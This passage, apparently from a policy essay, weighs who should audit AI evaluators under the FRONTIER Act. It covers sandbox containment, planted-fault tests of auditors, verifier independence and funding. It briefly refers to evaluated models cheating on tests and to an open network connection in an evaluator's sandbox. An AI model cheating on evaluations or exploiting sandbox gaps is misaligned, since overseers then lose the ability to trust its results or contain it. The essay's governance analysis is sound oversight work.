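| Government licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act | Unlikely. The licence covers auditors of developers, though one of them might have looked at tests run by suppliers. | No. AISI is a foreign government body. |
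| Parliament or a public auditor | No. Irregular is a private firm working for private customers. | Perhaps, if an audit had already been under way. Most start after a visible failure. |

An annual inspection would probably have come too late in the Irregular case. If the connection opened in January and an inspector visited once a year on a random day, the chance of a visit before the April incident would be about one in four. The inspector would also have to pick the right test environment. A rule requiring evaluators to test the network before every run would work much better, and the inspector's main job would then be to check that they did.

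A yearly audit of AISI would have had the opposite problem. The auditor might have approved the open network when the models were weaker and approval seemed reasonable. OpenAI's disclosure and AISI's own findings on cheating both appeared in the few days before the incident. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors of developers start a new review after a major release or a serious incident. The same rule for evaluators would have given AISI two reasons to stop and think, one when it received Mythos 5 and another when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

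None of the five answers would clearly have caught both failures, and the details of the check seem to matter more than who orders it. For private evaluators, the most practical arrangement would be for an independent team to test sandboxes without warning, and for developers to refuse to supply a model to any evaluator that fails. This wouldn't need a new law. Parliament would still be the more natural authority over AISI, perhaps with the same technical team doing the tests.

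### Who audits the last auditor?

Any such team could be careless too, so someone would have to check it. Another layer of auditors helps only if they examine something new. If three layers each missed half of all faults, for unrelated reasons, only one fault in eight would get past all three. If the second and third layers just read the first layer's paperwork, half would still get through.

For containment, the chain of auditors can end quite early, because somebody can test the auditor with a planted fault, just as an organiser could test evaluators. The person who plants the fault doesn't need to be wiser than the auditor or hold a higher rank. This test doesn't work for judgements about whether a developer has reduced its risks enough, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

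The FRONTIER Act handles those judgements through a chain of political accountability. Verifiers would answer to Commerce, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers were independent and whether there were enough of them. Voters, at the end of the chain, can't inspect a sandbox, so the chain depends on officials publishing enough for journalists and outside researchers to notice a failure. The bill also lets the public report incidents confidentially, so victims could bypass every auditor in the chain. However, officials would have to review developers' reports but could ignore those from the public.

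### Strict rules and too few evaluators

Demanding rules could leave almost nobody qualified to do the work. An opinion piece by amuseonx, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, compares the FRONTIER Act to a bridge inspection system in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. The numbers are invented, but the worry is reasonable. Only the largest developers would need a verifier, and they already share a few evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" because the field is so undeveloped.

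The shortage could do more than delay verification, because the bill requires developers to hire a verifier only after the government has licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. If the independence test were so strict that nobody passed, the requirement would never take effect. If only one organisation passed, every large developer would have to hire it, and officials would find it very hard to revoke its licence.

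METR is one of the likelier candidates to be a verifier under this system, but the companies it verified would normally pay it. METR could accept their money and give up its policy of refusing it, which is what makes METR attractive, or donors could pay for verification that the law requires of some of the richest companies in the world. A levy on developers would avoid both outcomes. The bill already charges them a fee to run its register, and Congress could add a second fee to pay verifiers from a common fund.

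The bill would let a verifier subcontract specialised work, so a small group with one rare skill could take part without running a whole assessment. The subcontractor would still have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier. Those rules are sensible, but they would exclude some of the people with the most experience of building tests for developers.

Regulators could also be stricter about some criteria than others. Evaluators can prove with little effort that a network is closed, so a demanding containment rule should exclude few competent teams. Long waiting periods between jobs would exclude many more, so regulators could phase them in as the field grows. A university group that tests a public model with its normal safeguards on probably needs no certificate. The strictest rules make most sense for evaluators who receive unreleased models or switch off safeguards, because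 their mistakes are the most likely to affect other people's systems.
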